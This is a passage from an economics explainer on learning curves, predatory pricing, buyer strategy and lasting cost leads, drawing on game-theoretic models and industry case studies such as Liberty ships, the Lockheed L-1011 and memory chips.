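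Neither definition compares price with cost. In the example, A preys on B at a first-period price of 12.20, well above the unit cost of 10, so pricing below cost isn't necessary for predation. It isn't sufficient either, because in the earlier version of this model, where neither firm could leave, two equal firms with γ = 1 sold below cost to gain experience.

### Who gains from a ban

Suppose the authorities could make A choose its output as if it had no influence on B's exit. The table compares the results for two ranges of B's fixed cost:

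| | Cost 5 to 15, predation | Cost 5 to 15, ban | Cost 9 to 14, predation | Cost 9 to 14, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-period outputs, A and B | 4.71 and 3.09 | 3.88 and 3.62 | 5.52 and 2.44 | 3.83 and 3.70 |
| First-period price | 12.20 | 12.50 | 12.04 | 12.47 |
| Chance that B exits | 29% | 15% | 66% | 8% |
| Consumers' gain, first period | 30.4 | 28.1 | 31.7 | 28.3 |
| Consumers' discounted gain, second period | 22.0 | 23.1 | 18.6 | 24.0 |
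| Total | 52.4 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 52.3 |

With the wider range, the ban hurts consumers because they lose more from the higher price now than they gain from a better chance of competition later. With the narrower range, the ban helps consumers because a small fall in B's profit has a large effect on its survival. The harmful predation also happens at a price above cost.

Cabral and Riordan prove more general versions of both results. A ban on predation hurts consumers if consumers and firms care little about the future, or if A has little influence on B's exit and B replaces only part of the output that A gives up. But a ban helps consumers if B would replace nearly all of that output and would rarely leave without predation. In that case, predation hardly lowers today's price, because B cuts its output as A expands. If B survives, its lost experience also offsets what A has learned. Predation's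 main remaining effect is to make monopoly more likely.

### Two outcomes in the same market

The two-period model gives A one chance to drive out B. In their 2014 paper, Besanko and colleagues let firms set prices, leave and enter in every period. Each firm decides whether to stay by comparing its future profits with a randomly drawn scrap value, the amount it would get by closing. The scrap value is equivalent to an avoidable fixed cost. A newcomer pays a setup cost, most of which it can't recover. Buyers can choose an alternative to both firms' products at a price of 10, and firms don't forget what they have learned.

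In the baseline, the progress ratio is 0.75, so unit cost falls from 10 to a floor of 3.25 at the fifteenth unit of know-how. The scrap value averages 1.5 and the setup cost 4.5. This market has three equilibria, one of them intermediate between these two:

| | Aggressive | Accommodating |
|---|---|---|
| Opening price at (1, 1) | −34.78 | 5.05 |
| Prices at (2, 1), leader and laggard | 0.08 and 3.63 | 5.34 and 6.29 |
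| Laggard's chance of leaving per period at (2, 1) | 22% | 0% |
| Long-run Herfindahl index | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Long-run average price | 8.26 | 5.24 |
| Long-run consumer surplus per period | 1.99 | 5.46 |
| Discounted consumer surplus | 104.2 | 109.1 |
| Discounted total surplus | 110.3 | 120.1 |

In the aggressive equilibrium, each firm offers to pay the first buyer almost 35 to take a product that costs 10 to make. The firm that makes the sale then charges close to nothing. At those prices, its rival has about a 3 percent chance of making the next sale, so nearly nine times in ten the rival leaves the market before its first sale. The survivor raises its price to about 8.6, and no newcomer enters. In the accommodating equilibrium, the laggard stays, catches up and ends with half the market.

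As in the market with forgetting, the equilibria differ only in what the firms expect. At the cost floor, a monopolist earns about 4.3 per period, while two duopolists together earn 2.0. Firms that expect the laggard to leave therefore cut their prices far more to win the first sale, and the winner then prices low enough that it makes sense for the laggard to leave.

Here too, the firms earn less when they compete harder for the lead. Their combined discounted profit is about 6 in the aggressive equilibrium and 11 in the accommodating one.

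These outcomes don't need unusual assumptions. In a 2012 draft, Besanko and colleagues vary one parameter at a time and find several equilibria at every progress ratio up to 0.80, and whenever σ, the strength of buyers' tastes, is below 1.10. Steeper learning, more similar products and higher scrap values make aggressive equilibria more likely. If the products are nearly identical, an aggressive equilibrium can exist even at a progress ratio of 0.99, where there is almost nothing to learn.

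The model has only two firms, however. With three, a firm that cut its price to drive out a rival would bear the whole cost, while the other survivor would share the benefit, so each might prefer to let the other cut its price.

### Building an advantage and denying one

The earlier split of the prize into advantage-building and advantage-denying parts helps explain these prices:

| Equilibrium and know-how | Firm's cost | Firm's price | Gain from building | Gain from denying |
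|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, (1, 1) | 10.00 | −34.78 | 45.9 | 0.9 |
| Aggressive, (2, 1) | 7.50 | 0.08 | 4.1 | 39.4 |
| Aggressive, (30, 1) | 3.25 | 1.24 | 0 | 41.7 |
| Accommodating, (1, 1) | 10.00 | 5.05 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Accommodating, (2, 1) | 7.50 | 5.34 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Accommodating, (30, 1) | 3.25 | 5.59 | 0 | 3.2 |

In the opening price war, each firm prices low to build a lead. Once a firm is ahead, it prices low almost entirely to keep the laggard from advancing. At (30, 1), for example, the leader has nothing left to learn but still sells at less than half its cost.

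Only 6.4 of the 39.4 at (2, 1) comes directly from preserving the laggard's chance of leaving in the current period. Most of the rest comes from keeping the laggard weak while it remains in the market. This part includes the benefit of future exits, because a weak laggard is likely to leave later.

### Removing the incentive to prey

Besanko and colleagues also compute what would happen if firms had to ignore some of these gains when setting prices. Here are the baseline results, again without the intermediate equilibria:

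| Firms must ignore | Equilibrium | Long-run price | Discounted consumer surplus | Discounted total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Aggressive | 8.26 | 104.2 | 110.3 |
| Nothing | Accommodating | 5.24 | 109.1 | 120.1 |
| All future gains | Accommodating only | 5.24 | 59.7 | 106.1 |
| All gains from denying | Accommodating only | 5.24 | 102.1 | 119.7 |
| Gains through exit in the current period | Aggressive | 8.19 | 98.1 | 110.6 |
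| Gains through exit in the current period | Accommodating | 5.24 | 109.1 | 120.1 |

The broadest ban eliminates the aggressive equilibrium, but it also stops firms from cutting prices to gain experience. Consumers are much worse off than under either original equilibrium because they lose the low early prices. The narrowest ban has little effect because the leader can still weaken the laggard now and benefit from its exit later. A ban on denying also eliminates the aggressive equilibrium, but it harms early buyers much less than the broadest ban does.

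The 2012 draft reports similar averages over three wide sets of parameter values. Banning all future gains lowers the long-run Herfindahl index by 0.11 to 0.20, from an average of 0.70, but cuts discounted consumer surplus by 47 to 65, from an average of about 120. A ban on denying lowers concentration by about as much but cuts discounted consumer surplus by only 2 to 3. It raises total surplus slightly in two of the sets and lowers it slightly in the third.

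So even the best of these bans usually leaves current buyers worse off to protect future ones. Besanko and colleagues suggest that authorities might get a similar result by convincing firms that predation won't work, for example through a few prominent cases. Firms would then have less reason to try it.

### How far competition falls short

In *How Efficient Is Dynamic Competition?*, Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2019) compare the equilibria of this model with the choices of an all-knowing planner who chooses prices, entry and exit to maximize the combined surplus of buyers and firms. They measure the shortfall from that maximum, the deadweight loss, as a share of the most value the industry could add.

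The loss is below 10 percent in more than 65 percent of the parameter combinations and below 20 percent in more than 90 percent. If firms ignore how today's price affects their future positions, the loss rises in more than 80 percent of the combinations, often by a lot.

This happens even though the firms behave very differently from the planner. Low prices in a price war mostly move money from firms to buyers, whereas a contest fought by lobbying would use up resources. In the worst equilibria, the contest also ends quickly, so surplus firms don't stay for long. In the best ones, too many firms enter and too few leave, but buyers benefit from more products to choose from.

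Deadweight loss combines everyone's gains and losses, so it can be small even when some buyers lose a lot. In the baseline's aggressive equilibrium, discounted total surplus is about 8 percent lower than in the accommodating one, but a buyer in the long run gets about 64 percent less surplus. The opening price war benefits earlier buyers, not the later ones who pay the monopoly price.

### Testing for predation

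Courts and antitrust authorities often test for predation by asking whether a firm sacrificed profit, that is, whether it charged less than would make sense if the low price did not harm competition. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2019) shows that the result depends on which gains count as legitimate. It compares five tests. One counts only short-run profit, and another also counts the gains from building an advantage. The other three, which include versions of Cabral and Riordan's definition and Ordover and Willig's, focus on the rival's exit in the current period.

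All five tests flag the price wars in the aggressive equilibrium. But the two broader tests also flag the prices in the accommodating equilibrium, where nobody is driven out. At (1, 4) they even flag the laggard, which is charging 6.82, below its cost of 10, to catch up. The three exit tests flag none of these prices, so they distinguish the two equilibria much better. As rules of conduct, however, they share the weakness of the narrowest ban above, and the aggressive equilibrium still exists under all three.

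An exit test also needs information that a court is unlikely to have, such as how much a price cut changed the rival's chance of leaving and what a monopoly would be worth. A simpler check for denying uses Spence's rule that the true cost of an extra unit never falls below the cost at the end of the learning curve. If a firm's price minus its markup is below that floor, the gain from building can't fully explain the price. But the opening price in the accommodating equilibrium also fails this check, because 5.05 minus a markup of about 2 is about 3.05, which is below the floor of 3.25.

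This problem has come up in disputes over televisions and computer chips. American television makers accused Japanese producers of predatory pricing in the 1960s and 1970s, but the low prices may have been a way to gain experience. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel about $1.5 billion over loyalty payments to computer makers. Intel argued that it was passing on the savings it made as the world's largest chip manufacturer.

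To prove predatory pricing under American law, a plaintiff must show that the price was below some measure of cost and that the firm could reasonably expect to recover its losses later. Cabral and Riordan's model suggests that the cost test can miss harmful predation. The recovery test may be easier to meet than courts have assumed, because the learning curve keeps new rivals out.

Still, they are cautious about turning their definition into law. A large output could mean that a firm is preying on its rival, or just that it has lower costs. A rival could also abuse such a rule. In their model, B could deliberately produce too little so that A's normal output counted as predatory, and then sue for triple damages.

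Other theories of predation assume that outsiders lack some information. For example, a low price may make a rival's investors unwilling to keep funding it, which could matter for AI labs that depend on outside money. In the learning-curve models, the laggard may leave even though everyone understands the market. But each buyer in these models purchases only once, so they have no reason to pay a little more today to keep the laggard in business.

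## Can buyers keep the laggard in the race?

Economists describe the one-time buyers in the price-setting models as atomistic. They choose the product that suits them best at today's prices, because other people will face the consequences of their choice.

An airline, a defense ministry or a company that uses several AI suppliers may expect to buy again, so it has to think about how many sellers will be left.

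### One buyer who always returns

*Managing Dynamic Competition* (Lewis and Yildirim, 2002) begins with a classroom experiment in which three groups of business students competed repeatedly to supply one buyer. Each seller's production cost fell from 200 to 100 over its first eight sales, and sellers also had a random cost of 10 to 50. In the reported run, the buyer twice passed over the lowest price to help one seller keep up with the others, but another seller won the last four of the ten rounds.

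Their model has two suppliers and a buyer who needs one unit in every period. Part of a supplier's cost falls with its own experience. The rest is temporary, and only the supplier knows it. The buyer holds an auction each period and decides how far to favor either bidder, but can't make promises about later auctions. This game has a single symmetric equilibrium, in which the buyer chooses the leader whenever

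leader's temporary cost − laggard's temporary cost ≤ ½ · advantage

advantage = cost gap + β · (total future value if the leader wins − total future value if the laggard wins)

The total includes the buyer's surplus and both suppliers' profits. The factor of one half comes from the auction. A buyer who can't observe costs does better by favoring the weaker bidder, because this pushes the stronger one to accept a lower payment.

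In Lewis and Yildirim's numerical example, the first four orders each lower a supplier's cost by 0.5, from 8 to 6. Temporary costs lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and β is 0.9. Here is what happens when the leader is one order ahead:

| Orders filled, leader and laggard | Cost gap | Effect of future value | Leader's advantage | Leader's chance of the next order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
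| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | +1.32 | 1.82 | 99.6% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.50 | +0.01 | 0.51 | 72% |
| 3 and 2 | 0.50 | −0.28 | 0.22 | 60% |
| 4 and 3 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 55% |

If the buyer ignored the future value, the leader would have a 72 percent chance in every row. In the last two rows, the buyer handicaps the leader to help the laggard move down its learning curve. In the first row, the buyer favors the leader, because so much learning lies ahead that concentrating the orders is worth more than keeping the two suppliers level. In that row, a supplier that has two orders when its rival has none wins every order after that.

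Lewis and Yildirim prove that when each order lowers cost by the same amount, the market tips to one supplier if these reductions are large enough compared with the temporary costs. If the reductions are small, the buyer uses both suppliers permanently. As β approaches 1, each supplier's share of the orders approaches half whatever its experience, much as it did for very patient sellers in Cabral and Riordan's model.

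Tipping does the buyer less harm here than in the models with exit. Both suppliers bid below cost for the first order, so the buyer pays 7.78 for a unit that costs 8.33 to make. Once a supplier that has won every order reaches the bottom of its curve, the buyer pays it 6.73 on average, compared with 6.67 if two fully experienced suppliers were competing. The price stays low because the buyer can threaten to give the next order to the excluded rival. In the model, that rival has no fixed costs and waits indefinitely, but a real rival might not wait.

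### What it costs to spread the orders

Supporting the laggard raises production costs and slows learning. In the last row of the table, the buyer sometimes chooses a unit that costs up to 0.45 more to make than the leader's would. Lewis and Yildirim prove that when the learning curve ends after two orders, the leader wins fewer orders than would be efficient.

Prices can also rise, since suppliers have less reason to bid low for a lead that the buyer will help to erase. In the example, the buyer's discounted surplus falls from 31.2 to 31.0 if a laggard with no orders catches up with a leader that has one.

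Making suppliers share what they learn has a similar drawback. Sharing helps the buyer if one supplier starts far enough ahead. If the suppliers start close together, the buyer loses more from weaker bidding than it gains from faster learning, though the suppliers would like to share.

A shortsighted buyer has the opposite effect. Lewis and Yildirim report that American defense procurement managers stayed in a post for about two years, while most major programs lasted 10 to 20 years. If each manager cares only about costs during their own tenure, and the suppliers are patient enough, the leader wins more orders than it would from a long-lived buyer, which speeds up both learning and the move toward a single supplier.

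### Several large buyers

Most markets have more than one buyer, which creates a free-rider problem. A buyer who chooses the laggard bears the full loss from the worse deal but gets only part of the benefit of later competition. Sweeting and colleagues represent that part with a parameter b, the share of future buyer surplus that each buyer expects to capture. At b = 0 buyers are atomistic, at b = 1 there is a single repeat buyer, and b = 0.2 corresponds to five equal buyers who take turns at random.

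The buyer's chance of choosing option k is proportional to

exp((value of the product − price + F_k)/σ)

where F_k is the surplus this buyer expects from its own future purchases after choosing k. With b = 0, every F_k is zero and only current prices and tastes matter.

Sweeting and colleagues add these buyers to the market where firms can exit, using the same baseline. In that market, a laggard never exits after making its first sale, so one purchase can secure competition permanently. Once the firms have finished learning, buyers' total future surplus is worth 114.6 under duopoly and 35.0 under monopoly.

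Suppose the industry is at (3, 1) in the aggressive equilibrium, where the leader charges 0.56 and the laggard 4.15. An atomistic buyer chooses the laggard 2.7 percent of the time. At the same prices, a buyer with a 10 percent share chooses it 30.6 percent of the time, as if the laggard had cut its price by about 2.8.

The laggard then has better prospects, so it is less inclined to leave. The leader gains less from pricing low to keep the laggard weak, because a laggard that stays is likely to make a sale soon anyway. As b rises, the aggressive and intermediate equilibria move toward each other until they meet and vanish at b = 0.142, which corresponds to about seven equal buyers. With a share of 15 percent, Sweeting and colleagues find only the accommodating equilibrium, in which both firms stay permanently. The result is numerical, but a second search method, which works backwards from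 the end of the learning curve, also finds no equilibrium leading to permanent monopoly above that share.

Buyers don't necessarily benefit. The accommodating equilibrium gives them more discounted surplus than the aggressive one but less than the intermediate one, which has lower early prices and only a modest risk of monopoly. Once only the accommodating equilibrium is left, a further rise in b reduces buyers' surplus, so seven equal buyers would lose by merging into one. Firms that expect buyers to favor whoever is behind compete less for the lead, which raises early prices. Total surplus also falls, because keeping the firms level delays learning.

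### How large a share is enough?

The 15 percent figure belongs to one set of parameters. Sweeting and colleagues also vary the market and the buyers:

| Change to the baseline | What it takes to remove the monopoly equilibria |
|---|---|
| None | A share just above 14% |
| Less varied tastes (σ = 0.8 instead of 1) | A share of 50% |
| A monopolist would have to split the gains from trade equally with each buyer | A share of 8% |
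| Four large buyers alongside one-time buyers | Large buyers make more than 79% of purchases, or about 20% each |
| Half the buyers have a lasting preference for each seller | A smaller share than in the baseline |
| Progress ratio above about 0.80 | Nothing, since only the accommodating equilibrium exists |

When the products are almost identical, monopoly equilibria can persist even with a single repeat buyer. The laggard then earns little from staying in the market, and a buyer who supports it has to turn down a much better offer.

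A buyer also has to be patient. After a purchase from the leader at (3, 1), the next prices in the aggressive equilibrium are 0.80 and 4.41. A purchase from the laggard ends the price war, and the next prices are 5.61 and 5.94. A large buyer who thinks mainly about its next order may therefore keep buying from the leader to prolong the price war. Even with only one buyer, the monopoly equilibria persist unless the buyer's discount factor is almost as high as the sellers'. That much patience is hard for an organization whose purchasing managers change every two years.

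Sweeting and colleagues find that a smaller share often suffices in the model with forgetting, even though the laggard may lose the know-how it gained from an extra sale. For a few parameter values, however, they find that a larger share adds equilibria.

The model also leaves out long-term contracts, which is a more serious gap. In the model, a buyer can protect itself from a future monopolist only by supporting the laggard. A real leader could guarantee its largest customers prices for several years, which would remove their reason to support the laggard and leave the laggard without the customers it needs.

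Sweeting and colleagues conclude that authorities should be more skeptical of predation claims in industries with several large, repeat customers. That seems reasonable where those customers buy order by order and look well ahead, but a customer's size alone is weak evidence that it does either.

### When buyers bargain over the price

Large customers often negotiate. Deng and colleagues add this to the model with forgetting, where neither firm can leave, and keep the assumption that each buyer purchases only once. The buyer negotiates a price with each seller separately and then chooses between them. Each negotiated price maximizes

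(buyer's gain from the agreement)^τ · (seller's gain from the agreement)^(1−τ)

taking the other price as given. The number τ is the buyer's bargaining weight. At τ = 0 the sellers set prices as before, and at τ = 1 every price equals production cost. For a seller with probability D of making the sale, the markup over cost minus the discounted prize becomes

σ / [1 − D + (τ/(1 − τ)) · D/ln(1/(1 − D))]

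which is the earlier σ/(1 − D) when τ = 0.

One might expect bargaining power to hurt the leader, whose markup is larger. It does cut that markup, but this makes the leader's product cheaper relative to the laggard's, so the leader sells more. The market with costs of 6 and 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and no forgetting gives these results while one firm is ahead:

| Buyer's weight (τ) | Discounted prize, leader and laggard | Markup gap | Leader's chance | Average length of the lead |
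|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 and 1.60 | 0.40 | 55% | 2.2 sales |
| 0.25 | 0.20 and 1.53 | 0.35 | 58% | 2.4 sales |
| 0.5 | 0.20 and 1.36 | 0.30 | 63% | 2.7 sales |
| 0.75 | 0.17 and 0.96 | 0.21 | 73% | 3.7 sales |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 88% | 8.4 sales |

Equal bargaining power would raise the leader's chance from 55 to 59 percent if the prizes stayed as they were at τ = 0. The change in the prizes raises it further, to 63 percent.

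The leader's prize barely changes between the first row and the third, although each future sale earns it less. If its chance of winning had stayed at 55 percent, its prize would have dropped from 0.20 to 0.06. The prize holds up because a leader who wins today can now expect to stay ahead for longer, which Deng and colleagues call the lead lengthening effect. This effect helps the laggard much less, because its next sale only brings it level.

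They prove that in any market with two levels of know-how, with or without forgetting, a little buyer bargaining power raises the leader's prize relative to the laggard's. This effect can reverse at high values of τ, as both prizes shrink to zero, but the leader's chance of making the sale keeps rising as τ increases.

### Thirty levels of know-how

With thirty levels, Deng and colleagues have to rely on computation. For progress ratios from 0.6 to 1 and forgetting rates up to 0.2, they find only one equilibrium whenever τ is 0.25 or more. The self-sustaining expectations that made the market with forgetting so hard to predict seem to arise only when sellers keep most of the gains from trade.

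That single equilibrium can be very lopsided. For progress ratios below 0.85 and forgetting rates below 0.03, the expected Herfindahl index after 32 sales rises from close to 0.5 at τ = 0 to close to 1 at τ = 0.5. The index would rise far less if sellers ignored the future. Where forgetting is faster, leads already last a long time without bargaining, so bargaining can't lengthen them as much and mainly reduces their value.

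More concentration can be efficient here because bargaining reduces the markup that slows the leader's learning. With slow forgetting, the market comes close to a planner's choices when τ is around 0.2 to 0.4. At a progress ratio of 0.75 and a forgetting rate of 0.023, a leader at (3, 1) would stay ahead for an average of 798 periods under the planner and 88.5 when sellers set prices.

This makes policy sensitive to something hard to measure. In the same market, Deng and colleagues calculate the taxes and subsidies on laggards' sales that would be ideal if sellers set prices. Once τ reaches 0.04, that scheme leaves the market less efficient than no scheme.

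A merger example shows how bargaining protects a lead. Two of four firms are ahead and together make at least 94 percent of sales. If they merge when sellers set prices, the laggards cut their prices to catch up, the merged firm's share drops to about half, and the merger loses money. When buyers and sellers bargain over prices (τ = 0.5), the laggards have less to gain from catching up, so the merged firm keeps its lead for much longer and the merger is profitable.

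### Why foresight and bargaining power can work in opposite directions

With logit demand, one equation covers both kinds of buyer:

σ · ln(leader's odds) = cost gap − β·(prize gap) − markup gap − (F_laggard − F_leader)

A far-sighted buyer adds the last term, which is positive when the buyer expects to be better off later with a stronger laggard. It then moves sales to the laggard at any given prices, so leads become shorter and firms have less reason to fight for them. The term is absent for a buyer who bargains hard but won't return. That buyer's bargaining shrinks the markup gap, so more sales go to the firm with the lower cost and leads become longer.

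When buyers bargain also matters. In Sweeting and colleagues' extension, buyers negotiate only with a firm that has already become a monopolist. This makes monopoly less profitable, so the leader has less reason to drive out its rival, and a share of 8 percent is enough to preserve competition. In Deng and colleagues' model, buyers also negotiate while the two firms are competing, when a lower markup helps the leader.

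A large customer is likely to have both foresight and bargaining power, and neither model shows which effect would be stronger. Deng and colleagues say that several of their results still hold when buyers also look ahead. But in their model the laggard can't leave the market, however little it sells. They suggest that if it could, buyers who bargained hard might make monopoly more likely by reducing the profits that keep a second seller in the market.

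## What have real industries shown about lasting cost leads?

The models take each firm's learning curve as given. In real industries, researchers have to estimate how fast costs fall with experience and how fast that experience loses its value, because know-how can't be observed directly and firms rarely publish their unit costs.

Most published progress ratios lie between 0.70 and 0.95, a range that covers very different markets. Suppose the laggard has a tenth of the leader's experience and both follow the same power law with no floor:

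| Progress ratio | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard's extra unit cost | 19% | 72% | 110% | 227% |

Cheaper labor might offset a 19 percent cost disadvantage, but probably not one of 227 percent. A modest error in the estimated ratio is easy to make and can therefore reverse a prediction about which firms survive.

### Learning or investment?

During the Second World War, American shipyards built large numbers of Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, and output per worker rose quickly. The design hardly changed, and economists believed the yards' equipment hadn't changed much either, so the ships became a textbook case of learning-by-doing.

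Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to assemble data on the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. The estimated rate of learning was sensitive to the new capital data. In a 1997 draft, Thompson links the labor savings at Calship, one of the largest yards, to more capital per worker and to lower ship quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

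Suppose experience alone cuts the labor per ship by 10 percent each time cumulative output doubles. During one doubling, the yard also installs 50 percent more capital per worker, which cuts labor by another 11 percent. The hours per ship fall to 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.80 of their former level, so a regression that omits capital estimates a progress ratio of 0.80 when the true one is 0.90. The difference matters to a laggard because buying equipment such as cranes can close only the part of the gap that comes from capital.

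The passage of time causes a similar problem, because better tools and materials reach all firms regardless of how much they have produced. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) estimate learning curves for successive generations of memory chips, with and without a time trend. On average, cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output without the trend, and by 18 percent with it. But adding the trend lowers the estimate for the one-megabit chip from 18 percent to 1 percent, and raises it for the four-megabit chip from 19 percent to 32 percent. The average therefore looks fairly reliable, but the curve for any one product is much less certain.

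We can't tell from the Liberty ships whether a cost leader would have taken over the market. The government bought the ships and allocated the orders, so a yard with lower costs had no rivals to drive out.

### How fast know-how disappears

Learning is easier to separate from other influences when output falls as well as rises. Output did both at Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, at rates of 4 to 42 a year. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) uses the labor hours for almost every plane.

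The hours needed to build each plane follow an ordinary learning curve, with a progress ratio of 0.70, up to the 112th plane. That plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose again, and a simple curve fitted to the whole production run misses most of these changes.

Benkard considers several explanations. Lockheed's machinists went on strike in late 1977, but hours per plane reached a second peak in March 1980, long after the strike ended. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest. Instead, they peaked as output recovered, when economies of scale should have lowered them.

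A model with forgetting fits much better:

know-how next month = 0.96 × know-how this month + planes built this month

A loss of 4 percent a month leaves 61 percent of the original stock after a year. The loss may be partly due to a union contract that let senior workers move into other people's jobs whenever employment changed. One opening or layoff could shift as many as ten people into work they had to relearn.

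Wartime shipyards seem to have forgotten even faster. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated a loss of about 25 percent a month, which leaves only 3 percent after a year. Since their figure comes from the same shipbuilding program in which unmeasured investment had distorted the learning estimates, it deserves some caution. The range of 4 to 25 percent still has a large effect on how long a lead can last:

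| Monthly loss | 4% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how at a steady rate of output | 25 months' production | 4 months' production |
| What remains of a 100-unit head start after two years | 38 units | 0.1 units |

The second row assumes that both firms produce equally after the head start.

Benkard's estimate of how fast the firm learned also rises when he allows for forgetting. The progress ratio falls from 0.70 to about 0.64, because the firm must have learned faster to offset what it forgot. A simple learning curve can obscure both processes when production is steady, as it usually was for military aircraft.

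Other industries may not lose know-how this quickly. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, which all rely heavily on labor and have high staff turnover.

### Fourteen years below cost

Lockheed sold the L-1011 below its variable cost for almost all of its 14-year production run. In *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft*, Benkard (2004) estimates that these sales lost about $2.5 billion, on top of another $2.5 billion spent on development.

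Staying in the market and selling at a loss could have been Lockheed's best choice at the time, even though it looks irrational or like an attempt at predation. The company always had a reasonable chance of future success, and each sale moved it down its learning curve. Benkard builds a model in which firms choose output, launch new planes and withdraw old ones, and finds that it roughly reproduces Lockheed's decisions. The match is more convincing because Benkard estimates costs and demand without assuming that firms behave as the model predicts.

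Lockheed's gamble failed. It was competing with a very similar plane, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, in a volatile market, and in 1978 it introduced a shorter version of the L-1011. Only about 70 percent of the experience from one version carried over to the other, so the first plane of the new version needed roughly 25 percent more labor than another plane of the old version. A firm that loses this much experience by shortening a fuselage can't expect to carry much of it over to an entirely new aircraft.

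Boeing made the first wide-body and stayed near the top, but Airbus became a lasting rival with support from European governments. Learning and development costs in the billions probably both helped keep the number of producers small. It's harder to say whether learning kept Boeing in front, because the L-1011 is the only one of these planes with detailed public cost data. Boeing's 747 was also much larger than any competing plane, which would have protected it even with a flat learning curve.

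The model's results support leaving such a market alone. Competition achieves about 90 percent of the welfare that an all-knowing planner could, and capping any one firm's market share would very probably make things worse, especially for buyers.

### When rivals learn from each other

In most of the models so far, a firm learns only from its own sales. Ghemawat and Spence (1985), in *Learning Curve Spillovers and Market Performance*, examined what happens when some of that learning reaches rivals, for example through departing engineers or shared suppliers.

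The two-period quantity model shows the main effects. Let s be the spillover share, meaning how much a firm learns from a rival's unit compared with one of its own. Firm i's second-period unit cost becomes

b − γ(q_i + s·q_j)

and its second-period output becomes

(a − b + γ(2 − s)q_i − γ(1 − 2s)q_j)/3

The gap between the firms' costs is now γ(1 − s) times the difference in their first-period outputs, so a spillover share s of 0.3 removes 30 percent of the gap. The firms also have less reason to expand early. A firm's early output still makes its rival produce less later if s is below ½, but makes the rival produce more if s is above ½, because the rival learns so much from it.

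Costs can fall even when incentives weaken. In the earlier example with γ = 0.3, raising s from 0 to 0.3 lowers each firm's first-period output only slightly, from 3.78 to 3.72. Each firm's second-period unit cost falls from 8.87 to 8.55 because it now learns from its rival too.

On a power-law curve, spillovers shrink a lead much more, because the laggard is on the steep part of the curve. The next table shows the laggard's extra unit cost in two markets at a progress ratio of 0.80. The leader has made ten times as many units as the laggard in both markets, but in the second the leader has made only 20 percent of the industry's total output and the laggard 2 percent.

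| Spillover share (s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 110% | 68% | 36% | 20% |
| Many firms | 110% | 32% | 11% | 5% |

With many firms, both the leader and the laggard learn mostly from everyone else, and their own records hardly distinguish them.

### Memory chips

The column for s = 0.3 is close to what Irwin and Klenow find in data on 32 firms and seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. A firm learns about 0.3 times as much from a unit made by another firm as from a unit of its own, whether the other firm is in the same country or abroad. The rest of the world had typically produced more than three times as much as any one firm, so most firms learned more in total from their rivals' production than from their own.

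Experience with one generation of memory chips rarely carried over to the next. Irwin and Klenow find substantial carryover in only two of seven cases. Each generation lasted only three to five years. Seven new firms entered with the 64K chip while five left, and four more entered with the 256K chip while three left. Only four of the 32 firms made all seven generations.

The early leaders generally did not stay ahead. The firm that introduced a chip often faced up to 20 competitors before the end of the chip's life, and Japanese producers displaced the American ones that had once dominated the industry. Faster learning doesn't explain that change, since Irwin and Klenow find no sign that Japanese firms had steeper learning curves or lower starting costs. Learning was strong, but too much of it spread to competitors, and too little of it lasted, to protect a leader.

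There is a weakness in using these estimates to study dominance. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares:

cost = price × (1 − market share/1.8)

Here "cost" means the cost of making a unit minus the value of what the firm learns from making it, and 1.8 measures how strongly demand responds to price. A firm with 18 percent of the market would have a cost equal to 90 percent of the price. The formula assumes that a bigger share means a lower cost, so it can't test whether low costs produce big shares. The spillovers may also partly reflect deals between firms, although joint-venture partners didn't appear to learn more from each other than from outsiders.

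In newer work on semiconductors, Goldberg, Juhász and their co-authors also find learning within firms and large spillovers across borders. They attribute the spillovers partly to customers and suppliers who work with chipmakers in several countries, and note that firms can choose to restrict them.

Research on electric-vehicle batteries must account for the same dynamic incentives. Barwick, Kwon, Li and Zahur (2025) model bargaining between Chinese battery makers and car makers. According to Deng and colleagues, the model simplifies the problem by assuming that firms expect future markups to equal current ones, whatever happens in the current negotiation. A battery maker in such a model can learn from production, but it has no reason to accept a lower margin today to earn a higher one after its rival falls behind. The model can therefore help measure learning, but it doesn't show whether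 learning would keep an early battery leader ahead.

### Why an experienced leader may reject a better method

In the memory-chip industry, a new product made old experience less useful. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) describes a case in which old experience holds the leader back. The theory is about countries, but the mechanism is the same for firms.

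Suppose the first unit costs 10 with an old method and 5 with a new one, and both follow the 85 percent curve. The leader has made a hundred units with the old method, which has brought its cost down to 3.40. Switching would raise its cost to 5, so it stays with the old method. A newcomer has no experience with either method, so it picks the new one. By its sixth unit, its cost is below 3.40 and falling much faster than the leader's.

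The newcomer must get through its first five units, and in the theory, lower wages in the lagging country make this possible. Here, wages about a third lower would be enough if labor were the only cost.

The argument fails if experience with the old method is nearly as useful with the new one, because the leader then starts ahead with the new method too. It also fails if even an experienced producer would do better with the new method from the first unit, or if the newcomer has no cheap labor, patient investors or government support to help it survive the early losses.

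A far-sighted leader can also escape the trap. In this example, switching would cost it about 3.2 extra over five units, but by the twentieth unit it would save almost 0.8 on each. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon assume that what one producer learns becomes available to the whole country, so in their model no single producer has much reason to pay for it. A firm that keeps its know-how to itself does have a reason, if it is patient and recognizes early enough how good the new method will become.

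### Space launch

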